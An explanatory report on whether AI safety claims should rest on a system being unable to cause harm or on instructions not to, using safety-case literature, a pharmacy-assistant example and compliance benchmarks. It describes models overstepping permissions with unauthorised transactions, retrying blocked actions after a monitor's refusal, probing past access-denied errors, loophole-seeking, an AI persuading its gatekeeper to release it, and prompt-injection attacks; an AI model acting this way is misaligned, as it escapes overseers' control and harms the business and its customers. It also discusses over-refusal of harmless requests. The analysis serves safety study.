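# Unable or told not to: two bases for claiming that an AI system is safe

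## What it means for a system to be unable, or to be told not to

A developer can give two kinds of reason for claiming that an AI system will not do something harmful. The system may be unable to do it because it lacks the knowledge, skill or means. Or it may be able to do it, but the developer has told it not to, in writing or through training. Companies give both kinds of reason, often in the same document, and the usual view is that inability is safer to rely on.

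Such reasons belong in a safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define in *Safety cases for frontier AI* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from older industries such as nuclear power, rail and petrochemicals, where regulators want to see and approve a safety case before they license a plant or an operator. The developer has to convince reviewers, who treat the system as unsafe until then. A complete case states its scope (which system, in which setting), its objective (how much risk is acceptable), its arguments and its evidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems. Its objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million, and its argument is that the system is not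 capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. A shop can use the same format for much smaller risks.

### Models and systems

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its core is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as a mathematical structure of interconnected nodes, loosely inspired by the brain. The network's weights are numbers that set how strongly one node acts on another. During training, software feeds the network very large amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Whatever the finished model has learned about French verbs or blood-pressure tablets is stored in those weights, but nobody wrote it there line by line, and nobody can look it up like a database entry. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee,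 Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers find out what a model can do after training instead of specifying it beforehand. A claim that a model is unable to do something is therefore a claim about abilities that nobody designed.

People then adapt the trained model to a job with prompts, fine-tuning and tools. The prompt is the text the model receives when it is used. A business usually puts standing directions at the top, followed by the customer's message. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a company's past conversations with its customers, and unlike a prompt, it changes the model's weights. Tools are software that the model can call by writing a request in a set format. For example, the model writes "look up order 4417", and the tool looks it up. Other tools might send an email or pay out a refund.

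In this report, a model is the trained network alone, and a system is the model together with its prompt, its tools, its data sources and any other models it can call. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two terms unclear in most of them. They propose a similar distinction, in which the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and the system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

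The boundary between model and system matters because a statement can be true of one and false of the other. Sun and colleagues note that Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures to it without changing the model, although the data may well have stayed embedded there. A system may also have capabilities that its model lacks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the objections to one inability argument, and one of those still open is that tools, memory and surrounding software might add a capability that was absent from the tested model. The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety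 & Security Chapter*, applies to models rather than systems. To try to allow for such additions, its signatories accept that their assessments should cover the system architecture and the other software into which someone may foreseeably build the model.

### The infant, the prisoner and the honest man

A capability is what a model or system can do when someone competent tries to get it to do so, which may differ from what it usually does. A model that has never written a sonnet for its owner may still be able to write one. An affordance is a means of acting that the surroundings provide, such as a payment tool or internet access. According to a summary of the European code by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers must examine capabilities, affordances and propensities (what a model tends to do) as sources of risk. An instruction is a direction not to do something,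 given in the prompt or instilled by training, that leaves the capability in place.

These terms distinguish three situations in which people might say that a model "won't" do something. The model may lack the knowledge or skill. It may have the skill but no affordance for using it. Or it may have both, and the only barrier is an instruction not to do it.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, illustrate the difference with a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, the claim that he won't steal it rests on what they call an inability argument. If he is in jail, it rests on a control argument. If he could take the diamond but does not, it rests on a trustworthiness argument. Their remaining category, deference, covers the case in which a credible AI advisor vouches for the system, much as an owner might accept the word of the head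 of a security firm that the diamond is safe.

An inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues use the term, must show that the system is incapable of the harm in any realistic setting. Those settings include an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. They also include release as an open-weight model, the term *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses for a model whose parameters anyone can download. Clymer and colleagues also require the developer to argue that the incapacity will last for as long as the system is in use, whatever it learns and however people modify it. Showing all this takes a good deal of testing.

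A control argument requires less, because the system can have any level of ability. It requires restrictions on the system and a reason to think they will hold even if the system tries its best to get around them. The argument no longer applies once the restrictions are removed. A trustworthiness argument needs no restrictions, but it rests entirely on the system's conduct. Evaluators watch the system in many circumstances, find that it follows the developer's rules, and infer that it will keep following them in circumstances they haven't seen. Clymer and colleagues name two ways this inference can fail. Users collectively may try harder than the evaluators did to get the system to break the rules, and some inputs that cause serious misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use. An instruction in a prompt depends on this kind of argument, because it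 works only if the model reliably follows it.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, and then on trustworthiness as AI systems grew more powerful. For some of the most serious risks, developers have already begun to move from inability to control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Those companies can no longer claim that their models are safe because they are unable to give such help. Most businesses that deploy AI face less serious risks and are freer to choose a weaker model, so they can still choose to rely on inability.

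### How the categories run together

The word "can't" obscures these differences, and so does some of the technical literature. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to classify the claims made in AI safety cases. They divide claims that rest on a limit to capability into two groups. In the control-based group, the limit comes from outside the model, for example because the system may call only approved tools. In the "intrinsic" group, the limit comes from inside the model, and this group includes both inability and trained refusal. In their sample intrinsic argument, the system is not capable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and safety training also makes it refuse "across tested scenarios".

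There is a logic to this, since Lee and colleagues sort by where the limit sits. They specify that a refusal produced by a filter around the model counts as control, and they acknowledge that their categories may overlap. But the two halves of the sample argument offer very different guarantees. The statement about incapacity is meant to hold however the model is modified, while the statement about refusal covers only the scenarios that someone tested and presupposes that the model has some means of refusing. In the terms of the diamond, "intrinsic" covers both the infant and the honest man, because neither is in jail. A reader who sees that heading on a safety case knows where to look for the safeguard, but not whether the model is unable to do the harmful thing or refuses to do it.

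One also cannot tell by talking to a system whether it is unable to answer or has been told not to. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of closely matched questions. One question in each set was unanswerable, for instance because it concerned a person who does not exist. Another concerned a real and sensitive target, so a model should decline it on grounds of safety or privacy. Two more, nearly identical in wording, were harmless and answerable. The researchers put the questions to three small open models and to versions of those models that they had trained further in both kinds of refusal. Because the replies to the two problem questions look much alike, the researchers measured what happened inside the network.

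For both safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge, Son and colleagues computed the average shift in the network's internal activity between the question it declined and a harmless counterpart. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between the two shifts was 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were closest. Differences between the two kinds of refusal became prominent mainly in the later layers. A simple classifier trained on safety refusals identified refusals for lack of knowledge with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but one trained on refusals for lack of knowledge identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues conclude that the network first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. They kept only questions on which all six models behaved as intended, so everyday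 refusals are probably harder to tell apart.

Their set-up also illustrates that declining for lack of knowledge is itself a behaviour that developers train into a model, so "I don't know" is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Without such training, a model that lacks an answer may well give one anyway.

### A pharmacy chain's assistant

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about opening hours, stock, orders and deliveries. The assistant must never give dosing advice on prescription drugs, and it must never give a customer money. The chain has two candidate builds. One uses a model with three billion parameters, small by present standards, fine-tuned on the shop's own dialogues with customers. The other uses a large general model with a prompt that limits it to the shop's business. Either would handle one million conversations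 a year, so a failure in one of every hundred thousand conversations would affect ten customers a year. The chain therefore has to replace "never" with a maximum failure rate before anyone can argue about whether a build meets the requirement.

For dosing advice, the large model has almost certainly learned a great deal of pharmacology, and "told not to" means that its prompt directs it to send such questions to a pharmacist. For the small model, "cannot" would mean that its weights contain no usable knowledge of doses, so that even a skilled and persistent questioner would get none out of it, and that nothing else in the system supplies that knowledge. Whether a three-billion-parameter model trained on shop dialogues meets this condition has to be tested, because its size doesn't settle the question. The chain can hardly confine either model like a prisoner in this case, since giving advice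 requires only the chat window, which the chain can't take away. It could filter the outgoing text.

Prohibitions on advice raise a further difficulty of their own, because a model with no knowledge of doses can still write "take two tablets every four hours". A wrong recipe for a weapon is nearly as safe as no recipe, but a wrong dose is more dangerous than a right one. The chain's rule forbids both right and wrong doses, whereas lack of knowledge rules out only right ones.

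Refunds are different because a model needs very little knowledge to issue one. If it has a payment tool, it only has to write one correctly formatted line of text, and it would be rash to rely on a small model getting the format wrong. Here "cannot" means that no tool in the system issues refunds, credit or vouchers. This depends on which tools are connected, so it can be as true of the large model as of the small one. In Clymer and colleagues' terms it is a control argument rather than an inability argument, though most people at the chain would just say that the assistant can't give refunds. "Told not to" means that the system includes the payment tool, perhaps because branch staff use the same software, and the assistant has an instruction never to use it for a customer. A promise of a refund in the chat falls somewhere in between, because any system that writes sentences can make one,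 and the chain may end up honouring it.

Of the two builds, many people would lean towards the one with the small model and no payment tool. A customer might persuade a capable assistant to disregard its instruction, or the assistant might interpret the instruction as permitting something the chain meant to forbid, but persuasion can't give an assistant a skill or tool it lacks. The general claim behind that preference, and the one to examine, is that inability is a more reliable basis than an instruction for calling a system safe.

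## Why inability looks like the stronger guarantee, and what the argument assumes

The main argument for preferring inability is about optimizers. An optimizer is any process that scores its options and picks the one with the highest score, as a chess program does with moves. If someone forbids its first choice, it picks the best remaining option, which may do the same harm and differ only in a detail that the wording of the ban doesn't cover.

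### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates the problem with the example of an imagined AI whose goal is human happiness. (Arbital was a reference site, written in large part by Eliezer Yudkowsky, on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.) At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it works out that heroin makes people happy and plans to give them some. The programmers penalise giving people heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, so it plans to research a new one. They penalise the AI for forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily.

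An AI that is forbidden to use one plan may switch to the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the most similar option that the prohibition doesn't cover. The new plan resembles the old one because whatever gave the old plan its high score is usually present in similar plans too. Each patch can look like a success until the AI's range of options grows again.

According to Arbital, this pattern is likely only under certain conditions. The system must be searching for actions that lead to some result, or doing a similar search. The domain must also be rich, with too many neighbouring options for anyone to describe them all. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who bans the centre square can check that none of the other eight serves the same purpose. Nobody can do that for all the chemicals and tricks that work roughly as heroin does. Finally, the designers must be unable to state completely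 what they value. Chess is rich, but its rules define a win exactly, so a chess programmer doesn't have to keep patching the definition.

Retail meets the last two conditions well enough. A shop can compensate a customer with a refund, store credit, a voucher, loyalty points, a free replacement or a discount on the next order. The pharmacy chain would struggle to list in advance which of these it objects to, and it presumably doesn't object to replacing a broken thermometer.

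This difficulty is easy to underrate because people interpret instructions without noticing that they are doing it. Arbital gives the example of "poisonous", which is a simple idea to a human but corresponds to a very irregular region in the space of possible molecules. "Don't do anything like that" feels like a short instruction for the same reason. Similarly, when a legislature bans a profitable practice, companies often adopt a close variant that barely complies, although Arbital concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms.

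### The argument in symbols

Let F be the set of harmful outcomes and B the set of outcomes that an instruction blocks. Let R, the reachable set, contain every outcome the system can bring about, directly or through what it can call. Without an instruction, an optimizer picks the highest-scoring member of R. If it is given an instruction and obeys it exactly, it picks the highest-scoring member of R that is not in B.

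An instruction therefore guarantees safety only if B contains all of F (F ⊆ B). If some harmful outcome lies outside B, safety depends on a harmless option happening to score higher. B actually needs to contain only the harmful outcomes that the system can reach, but a developer who doesn't know exactly which outcomes are in R can't rely on this weaker condition. Inability guarantees safety only if R and F have no members in common (R ∩ F = ∅). The scores then make no difference, because every option open to the system is harmless.

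Suppose the chain has trained its assistant to earn high satisfaction ratings, and a customer complains about a damaged order. The assistant's options score as follows.

| Option | Score | Harmful (in F)? | Open after a ban on "refunds"? | Open with no means of payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 9 | Yes | No | No |
| Store credit of equal value | 8.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hand over to staff | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
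| Apology | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

Store credit counts as harmful because the chain's rule forbids giving customers money, and credit works like money for anyone who shops there. But the instruction mentions only refunds, so the assistant issues the credit. An assistant that cannot issue refunds or credit refers the customer to staff instead.

A sterner instruction wouldn't help. If the chain penalises refunds in training instead of banning them, any penalty above half a point makes store credit the best option, so a penalty of a hundred points achieves no more than a penalty of one. The chain has to name store credit too. B then contains every harmful option in the table, and the instructed assistant hands the customer over, as the other one does. The two guarantees are therefore equal when the list of options is complete.

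Inability protects better than instruction when the list of harmful options is incomplete. Suppose the payment software can also issue goodwill vouchers, an option that would score 8.2 but that nobody at the chain remembered. The instructed assistant issues a voucher, but an assistant without the payment tool can't, even though nobody thought of vouchers. Taking away a means removes the harmful options people failed to list along with the ones they listed, which is the main reason for thinking that inability is the stronger guarantee.

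Arbital itself recommends listing what the system may do instead of what it may not. If A is the set of permitted outcomes, the system chooses only from A, and it is safe if A and F have no member in common. Leaving an item out of A makes the chain's service slightly worse, whereas leaving one out of B costs it money. The prompt for the large model already takes this form, since it limits the model to the shop's business. But permissions have to be put into words, just as prohibitions do. A customer who asks how many boxes of a blood-pressure tablet to order for the month is asking about the shop's business, but the answer "two" also tells him how many tablets to take a day.

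### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky rejects the step from his account of loopholes to a preference for systems that are unable to do harm. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, he asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then do harm, he counts this as a bug, however remote the situation. He compares it to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. NASA engineers who discovered this would conclude that the rocket's program handled some general case wrongly, even if the next alignment was a century away.

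On this view, a safety argument should never depend on guesses about what an advanced agent can't know or do, because people have no good way of working out the upper limit of such an agent's power. Yudkowsky allows limits as a second line of defence. For example, makers who have designed an AI that doesn't want unauthorised contact with the outside world may also put its computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

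Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* applies the same thinking to internet access. A directed AI uses the internet well because it wants to do good and understands how. A limited AI leaves a new internet connection alone because its programmers haven't yet approved the internet as something for it to think about. Opposition means cutting the cable to an AI that would misuse the connection. The article accepts direction and limitation as primary safeguards, and opposition only as a fallback.

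By this standard, the pharmacy assistant without a payment tool is a case of opposition. Its highest-scoring option is still a refund, at 9, and only the missing tool prevents it from paying one. Arbital asks designers to assume that the AI will get internet access "on some random Tuesday". For the pharmacy, a similar change would be a software update that connects the branch payment tool to the website, which is much more likely than the assistant becoming omnipotent. After that update, the assistant would begin paying refunds. The scores were already wrong, but the chain couldn't tell because the assistant had no opportunity to act on them.

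However, a system passes the test only if it would behave well with unlimited power, and nobody can grant it unlimited power to find out. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the practical side of this problem. Anyone who relies on an AI's motivations trusts it to reject harmful options, but can't check that it will reject real ones without running a real risk. Where a mistake could be irreversible, this is a serious argument for removing the options instead. The argument is weaker for a pharmacy, which can test its assistant with a dummy payment tool.

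A second reply is that today's models, unlike the agents Yudkowsky had in mind, can be measured. The chain would be buying a model with fixed weights, and it can test the model's limits, rather than guess at them, before putting it on the website.

Clymer and colleagues rate safety arguments for practicality, maximum strength and scalability. They rate the inability argument from capability evaluations (tests of whether a system can perform particular dangerous tasks) as strong on the first two and weak on scalability. A strong rating for practicality means that a frontier company could make the argument within a year without fundamental research advances. They lower this rating to "moderate - strong" in their detailed discussion, because the assumptions behind the tests need more study. A strong rating for maximum strength means that the argument could bring the risk of catastrophe below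 an acceptable level by itself. That requires a wide margin of safety, since later improvements in the software around a model might make it more dangerous. Their example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, an early and weak language model.

The inability argument gets a weak mark for scalability because it stops working as systems become more powerful and useful. Clymer and colleagues consider a system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. Such a system would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself across the internet and earn enough money to support itself.

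A pharmacy chain can accept weak scalability because it only wants a shop assistant. Its difficulty is that the ratings are for catastrophes, which take a great deal of skill to cause, so a weak model can fall short by a comfortable margin. Giving a refund, however, takes almost no skill, and common doses are printed on the box. The smaller the harm, the weaker the model that can cause it, and a model far too weak to help a terrorist may still be able to state a common dose of paracetamol. The chain therefore can't be as confident that a weak model is unable to give dosing advice as people rightly are that GPT-2 is unable to cause a catastrophe.

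### Whether anything is searching for gaps

The loophole argument also assumes that the AI system is searching for loopholes. In the discussion under Arbital's page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts the reasoning but doubts its application. A design that maximises some quantity and then subtracts penalties for bad solutions looks "totally doomed" to him for many reasons, so he treats the loophole problem as a reason not to build such systems at all. He expects reasonable people to work on other designs, and he suggests that researchers who shrug off the problem may not expect sophisticated AI systems to pursue explicitly represented goals.

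Yudkowsky replies that the disagreement may be about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He expects they will, and is ready to bet that this includes the approval-based agents Christiano favours, which choose actions according to how a human overseer would rate them. He also promises to edit the page to say that the problem arises from pursuing consequences, or from limited maximising, in a rich domain where nobody can specify values precisely. This is a substantial concession, because the problem then applies only to certain kinds of system, and a developer can ask whether a given model is one of them.

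How likely a language model is to exploit loopholes depends on how it was trained as well as how capable it is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained only to reproduce the patterns of human text has no goals, but that developers typically add some when they train it to follow instructions and reward it for answers people like. A small model that learned its job by imitating the shop's past dialogues mostly writes what an employee would have written, while a model trained to raise satisfaction ratings is closer to the optimizer in the table. The small build may therefore be less prone to exploit loopholes because of its training rather than any inability.

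Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that the safety of an AI with goals can rest on its scruples, meaning its readiness to reject certain kinds of action, much as an honest person rejects theft without first calculating the gain. This tolerates more error than giving an AI goals that stay good under extreme optimization. He adds that an AI's satisfaction with its best harmless option also helps keep it from misbehaving. In the table, the chain could apply this by training the assistant to value a handover at 9.5 instead of 6. The assistant would then pass customers to staff even though every payment option was still open and none was prohibited. Carlsmith grants that an AI with some long-term goals may look for a plan that its scruples happen to permit, so the nearest unblocked strategy remains a worry.

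A model may also extend a prohibition beyond its wording. A new employee who is told on successive days not to give refunds, store credit or vouchers will work out that customers are to get nothing of monetary value. If a model generalises from examples in the same way, B expands from the listed items to the whole category they were meant to convey. Language models are better placed to do this than the AI in the heroin story because, as Carlsmith points out, they learn human concepts such as harmlessness early in training. He adds that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

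Arbital is sceptical of learning from examples because any set that people could assemble would probably miss some of the ways an option can go wrong. An assistant can also generalise too far from the examples and refuse to explain the shop's refund policy. To handle doubt about what an instruction means, Bengio and colleagues propose a system that would weigh all the plausible interpretations and could reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them. B would then cover anything that at least one reasonable reading forbids, though the system would be somewhat less useful.

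The pharmacy's prohibition still faces a search for loopholes, because customers look for them too. Somebody who wants money back will ask for a refund, then for credit, then for a goodwill voucher, and in a million conversations a year some will use wordings that the chain never considered. A model without any goals of its own can still give in to such requests. Christiano's objection is good against an argument about a scheming maximiser, but much weaker when the public can repeatedly test a prohibition.

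### Systems without goals

The loophole argument leads Bengio and colleagues also to propose building capable systems that don't pursue goals at all. They divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree, and claim that the danger of losing control of an AI requires all three. If so, removing any one would remove most of that danger. The pharmacy's small model has limited intelligence, and either build has limited affordances if it lacks a payment tool. Bengio and colleagues discuss narrow systems of this kind, trained on restricted data for a single task or derived from a larger model. They think these might be safe to operate if the limits are tight enough, but they don't claim that the risk disappears.

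Their own design, Scientist AI, keeps intelligence high and removes goals. It would form explanations of the data it has observed and use them to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. A goal, in their sense, is a preference for one state of the world over another, such as a chess program's preference for winning. A program that sorts pictures and has learned only to match its data has no preference, but it acquires one if its developers count mistakes about one kind of picture double. A system with no preferences about outcomes has no reason to look for the ones that B missed.

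Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give this a mathematical form in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Training must never reward the predictor for the effects its predictions have on the world. The remaining danger is a predictor that, by accident, underestimates harm across many questions in a coordinated way. They prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the share of predictors that are dangerous before training, taken at whichever level of training error makes that share largest. The second is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. For illustration, a share of one in a billion and a factor of a thousand would make the probability at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small but haven't measured either. They also give requirements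 for the crucial step of preparing the training data, but no finished algorithm for doing it.

The guarantee covers only the predictor, not deliberate misuse, hostile questions or any agent that someone builds around it. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 how easily a person could build such an agent. A program repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds the result back. The predictor still has no preferences, but the combined system pursues a goal and can search for gaps like any other optimizer.

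*AI Safety* (2026) uses the predictor as a supervisor instead. When another component proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and a deployment layer compares them with safety thresholds before permitting the action. Somebody still has to decide which consequences count as harmful, so configuring the supervisor still requires describing F.

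### What each guarantee has to establish

Both guarantees must cover every harmful outcome. An instruction must prohibit all of them, and a system that is safe through inability must be unable to cause any of them. A single exception refutes either guarantee. Only the instruction also requires the assumption that the system will obey.

Showing that a system cannot cause a harm can involve the same kind of list that makes instructions unreliable. In the inability argument that Clymer and colleagues describe, a team of testers first lists the strategies by which the system or its users could cause the harm. They acknowledge that the team will inevitably miss some, so the developer must argue that the testers are roughly as good at finding strategies as the people and systems they are guarding against. A strategy missing from the list can defeat this argument, much as a voucher can get around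 a ban on refunds that doesn't mention vouchers.

Some of the missing strategies work through people. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* examines an AI that can only answer questions, and finds persuasion to be its most dangerous tool. Yudkowsky played such an AI in a series of experiments and persuaded his human gatekeeper to release him in three cases out of five, though the gatekeepers stood to win ten dollars by refusing. The pharmacy assistant doesn't need to be that persuasive. It can hand a customer over with a note that a refund is due, and a busy member of staff may pay it. If the assistant's training has taught it that such notes please customers, this handover scores higher than a plain one, and the assistant has found a way to get nearly the same result as a refund without a payment tool. A tool for correcting orders would give it another way if the tool could set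 a price to zero.

Crude limits on an AI's reach can be harder to defeat than sophisticated ones. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* observes that an AI might conceivably defeat a sophisticated electronic lock but can't kick down a wall without limbs. Crude limits can also be easier to check. If a system has four tools, an engineer can go through their functions one at a time and see whether any of them moves money. For refunds, then, the chain can come close to proving its claim about the tools, and it can tell staff to verify what the assistant writes in its notes. The chain can't check dosing advice this way, because the assistant acts by writing sentences, and the chain can't go through every sentence a model might write.

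## Measuring what an instruction achieves

An instruction with gaps in its wording may still prevent most of the harm, so its value depends on how often the system follows it. Measured compliance ranges from about a third of test runs to nearly all of them. Much of that variation comes from what the tests require the model to do, and some comes from the way instructions work.

### How instructions work

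Developers call the standing directions at the top of a prompt the system prompt. Those directions and the customer's message both affect how likely each possible next word is. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy chain's large model how many ibuprofen tablets to take. In this invented example, the reply might begin with "Take" 60 per cent of the time and with "Please" 5 per cent if there is no system prompt. If a system prompt instructs the model to refer such questions to a pharmacist, the reply might begin with "Take" 0.5 per cent of the time and with "Please" 95 per cent.

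The model computes a score z for every word in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, so that a word w has the probability

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v),

where the sum runs over all the words v. A prompt raises some scores and lowers others, but an exponential is never zero, so no prompt makes a word impossible. Some software discards the least likely words before choosing one. Even then, there are many ways to state a dose, and the prompt has to make all of them unlikely. The weights stay the same throughout, and so does whatever the model has learned about ibuprofen.

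The system prompt and the customer's message are both just text to the network, so developers train models to give some sources priority over others. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) puts the system prompt first, then the user, then the earlier conversation, then whatever the tools return. Dedicated training typically enforces such a ranking, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), but a model can still give the user's request more weight than the system prompt. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn fewer than five levels of priority, and that it is unclear whether they can generalise to more. A pharmacy chain would already need five to rank head office, the branch, the pharmacist, the customer and the stock database separately.

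A model must also recognise which text is an instruction. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, a system prompt prohibits sharing project details outside the organisation, and a tool then returns an email. Depending on the context, the same email is either information to process or a request to share the details. Similarly, a note on a pharmacy order that reads "refund customer" could be a record of a past refund or an instruction to issue one now.

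Refusal training, unlike a prompt, changes the weights. Developers reward the model for declining certain requests until it is likely to decline anything it recognises as similar. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that such training teaches the model to use a capability selectively, depending on how legitimate and harmless a request appears, rather than removing the capability. If a model has been trained to refuse dosing advice, the training may have no effect on its answer to a customer who asks how many boxes of a blood-pressure tablet to order for the month, because the customer doesn't appear to want dosing advice.

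A stricter prompt won't necessarily help the model recognise that question either. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts affect how readily a model refuses in general (response bias) more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability). Both terms are used in research on how people detect faint signals. The prompts in the study range from vague ones ("Respect the instruction hierarchy") to explicit ones that include instructions for conflicts that can't be resolved.

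To see why the difference matters, suppose the model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the averages refuses 84 per cent of the harmful requests and 16 per cent of the harmless ones. If a stricter prompt lowers the threshold by one standard deviation, the model refuses 98 per cent of the harmful requests, but also half the harmless ones. With the stricter prompt, the chain's assistant would answer fewer dosing questions and refuse to help more customers who only want to know whether the shop stocks 500 mg tablets.

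### Rules that nobody contests

Models break rules even when nobody tries to persuade them to, especially when they have many rules to follow. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) counted an average of 5.1 guardrails, or rules for the model's conduct, in system prompts from two public collections. It then added varying numbers of rules to the prompt of a real adventure game. Although the test involved no conflicting requests, tools or long conversations, the models of early 2025 still struggled to follow many rules reliably.

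*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on writing short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules that a program could check, such as a required first word and a ban on exclamation marks. Each model wrote 960 essays. With 80 rules, no essay followed all of them, whatever the format of the list.

Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that follows each rule 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, follows all of ten rules in 60 per cent of its answers and all of 80 in under 2 per cent. But the result also held when the researchers counted only the five rules that appeared in every prompt, so the extra rules apparently made the models worse at following the original ones. The chain has two prohibitions that really matter, so it has good reason not to add seventy directions about tone and punctuation.

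Rules about punctuation are a rather artificial test. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) used prohibitions like those companies write for their own assistants. It gave models forbidden queries with and without the company's policy in the system prompt. Every model committed fewer violations with the policy. The drop was largest in qwen3-32b, an open model that had committed more violations than the OpenAI and Meta models when relying on its general training alone.

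*SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their makers' published guidelines. On a scale where 1 means full compliance, Anthropic's models scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. Each score came from a judge model made by the same company, but averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar results. The companies had written the guidelines and trained their models on them, yet the models still fell well short of full compliance. Later models may do better.

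### Rules under pressure

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following an instruction from deciding which of two conflicting instructions to follow. The pharmacy chain needs its AI system to do both, because a customer who asks for a dose is asking for something the prompt forbids.

The best recent models do very well when their developers test whether users can override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, reports a score of 99.99 per cent for Astra, released in September 2026. However, OpenAI had trained Astra against automated attacks of the same general type as those in the test. An outside company, Gray Swan, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that placed malicious instructions in the material the model was working on. An attacker given 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding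 at least once, down from 27.0 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, determined users can still get round the safeguards of every system that British government testers have examined, although it takes longer than it used to.

For a shop, the most useful test in the system card measures how often models make unauthorised transactions. OpenAI had four models carry out tasks in realistic workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales applications. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. Each model did the tasks with and without a written policy on when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The table gives the results.

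| Model | Without the written policy | With the written policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

A one-page written policy cut the rate by about four fifths in the three GPT-5.6 models. Astra improved much less, because its training had already made it more careful. With the policy, all four models had rates between 4 and 8 per cent. The older models with the policy did about as well as Astra, the newest, did without it. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred in 4.3 per cent of cases without it and 4.5 per cent with it.

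In the table, larger or more capable models are not consistently more or less obedient. On the system card's test of clinicians' questions, which is a rough guide to ability, Luna scores lowest, followed by Terra, Sol and Astra. Sol made the most unauthorised transactions of the four and Astra the fewest. *ScopeBench* (2026) also found no clear pattern when it gave eight models 30 tasks with stated limits on what they might touch. The share of runs in which a model stayed within its limits ranged from 34.4 to 86.7 per cent, and the most capable models were spread widely over that range. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 10 percentage points more of the tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its rate of staying within the limits was 35.6 points higher. The pilot was small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A buyer has to measure obedience separately, because a model's general ability doesn't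 predict it.

How clearly a restriction is stated also seems to matter. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor had just blocked an action and told the model not to try anything substantially similar. Sol tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, the simplest form of the nearest unblocked strategy. Astra never tried. In another test, the model met only an obstacle such as an "access denied" error, and Sol looked for a way past it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. The tests also differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose.

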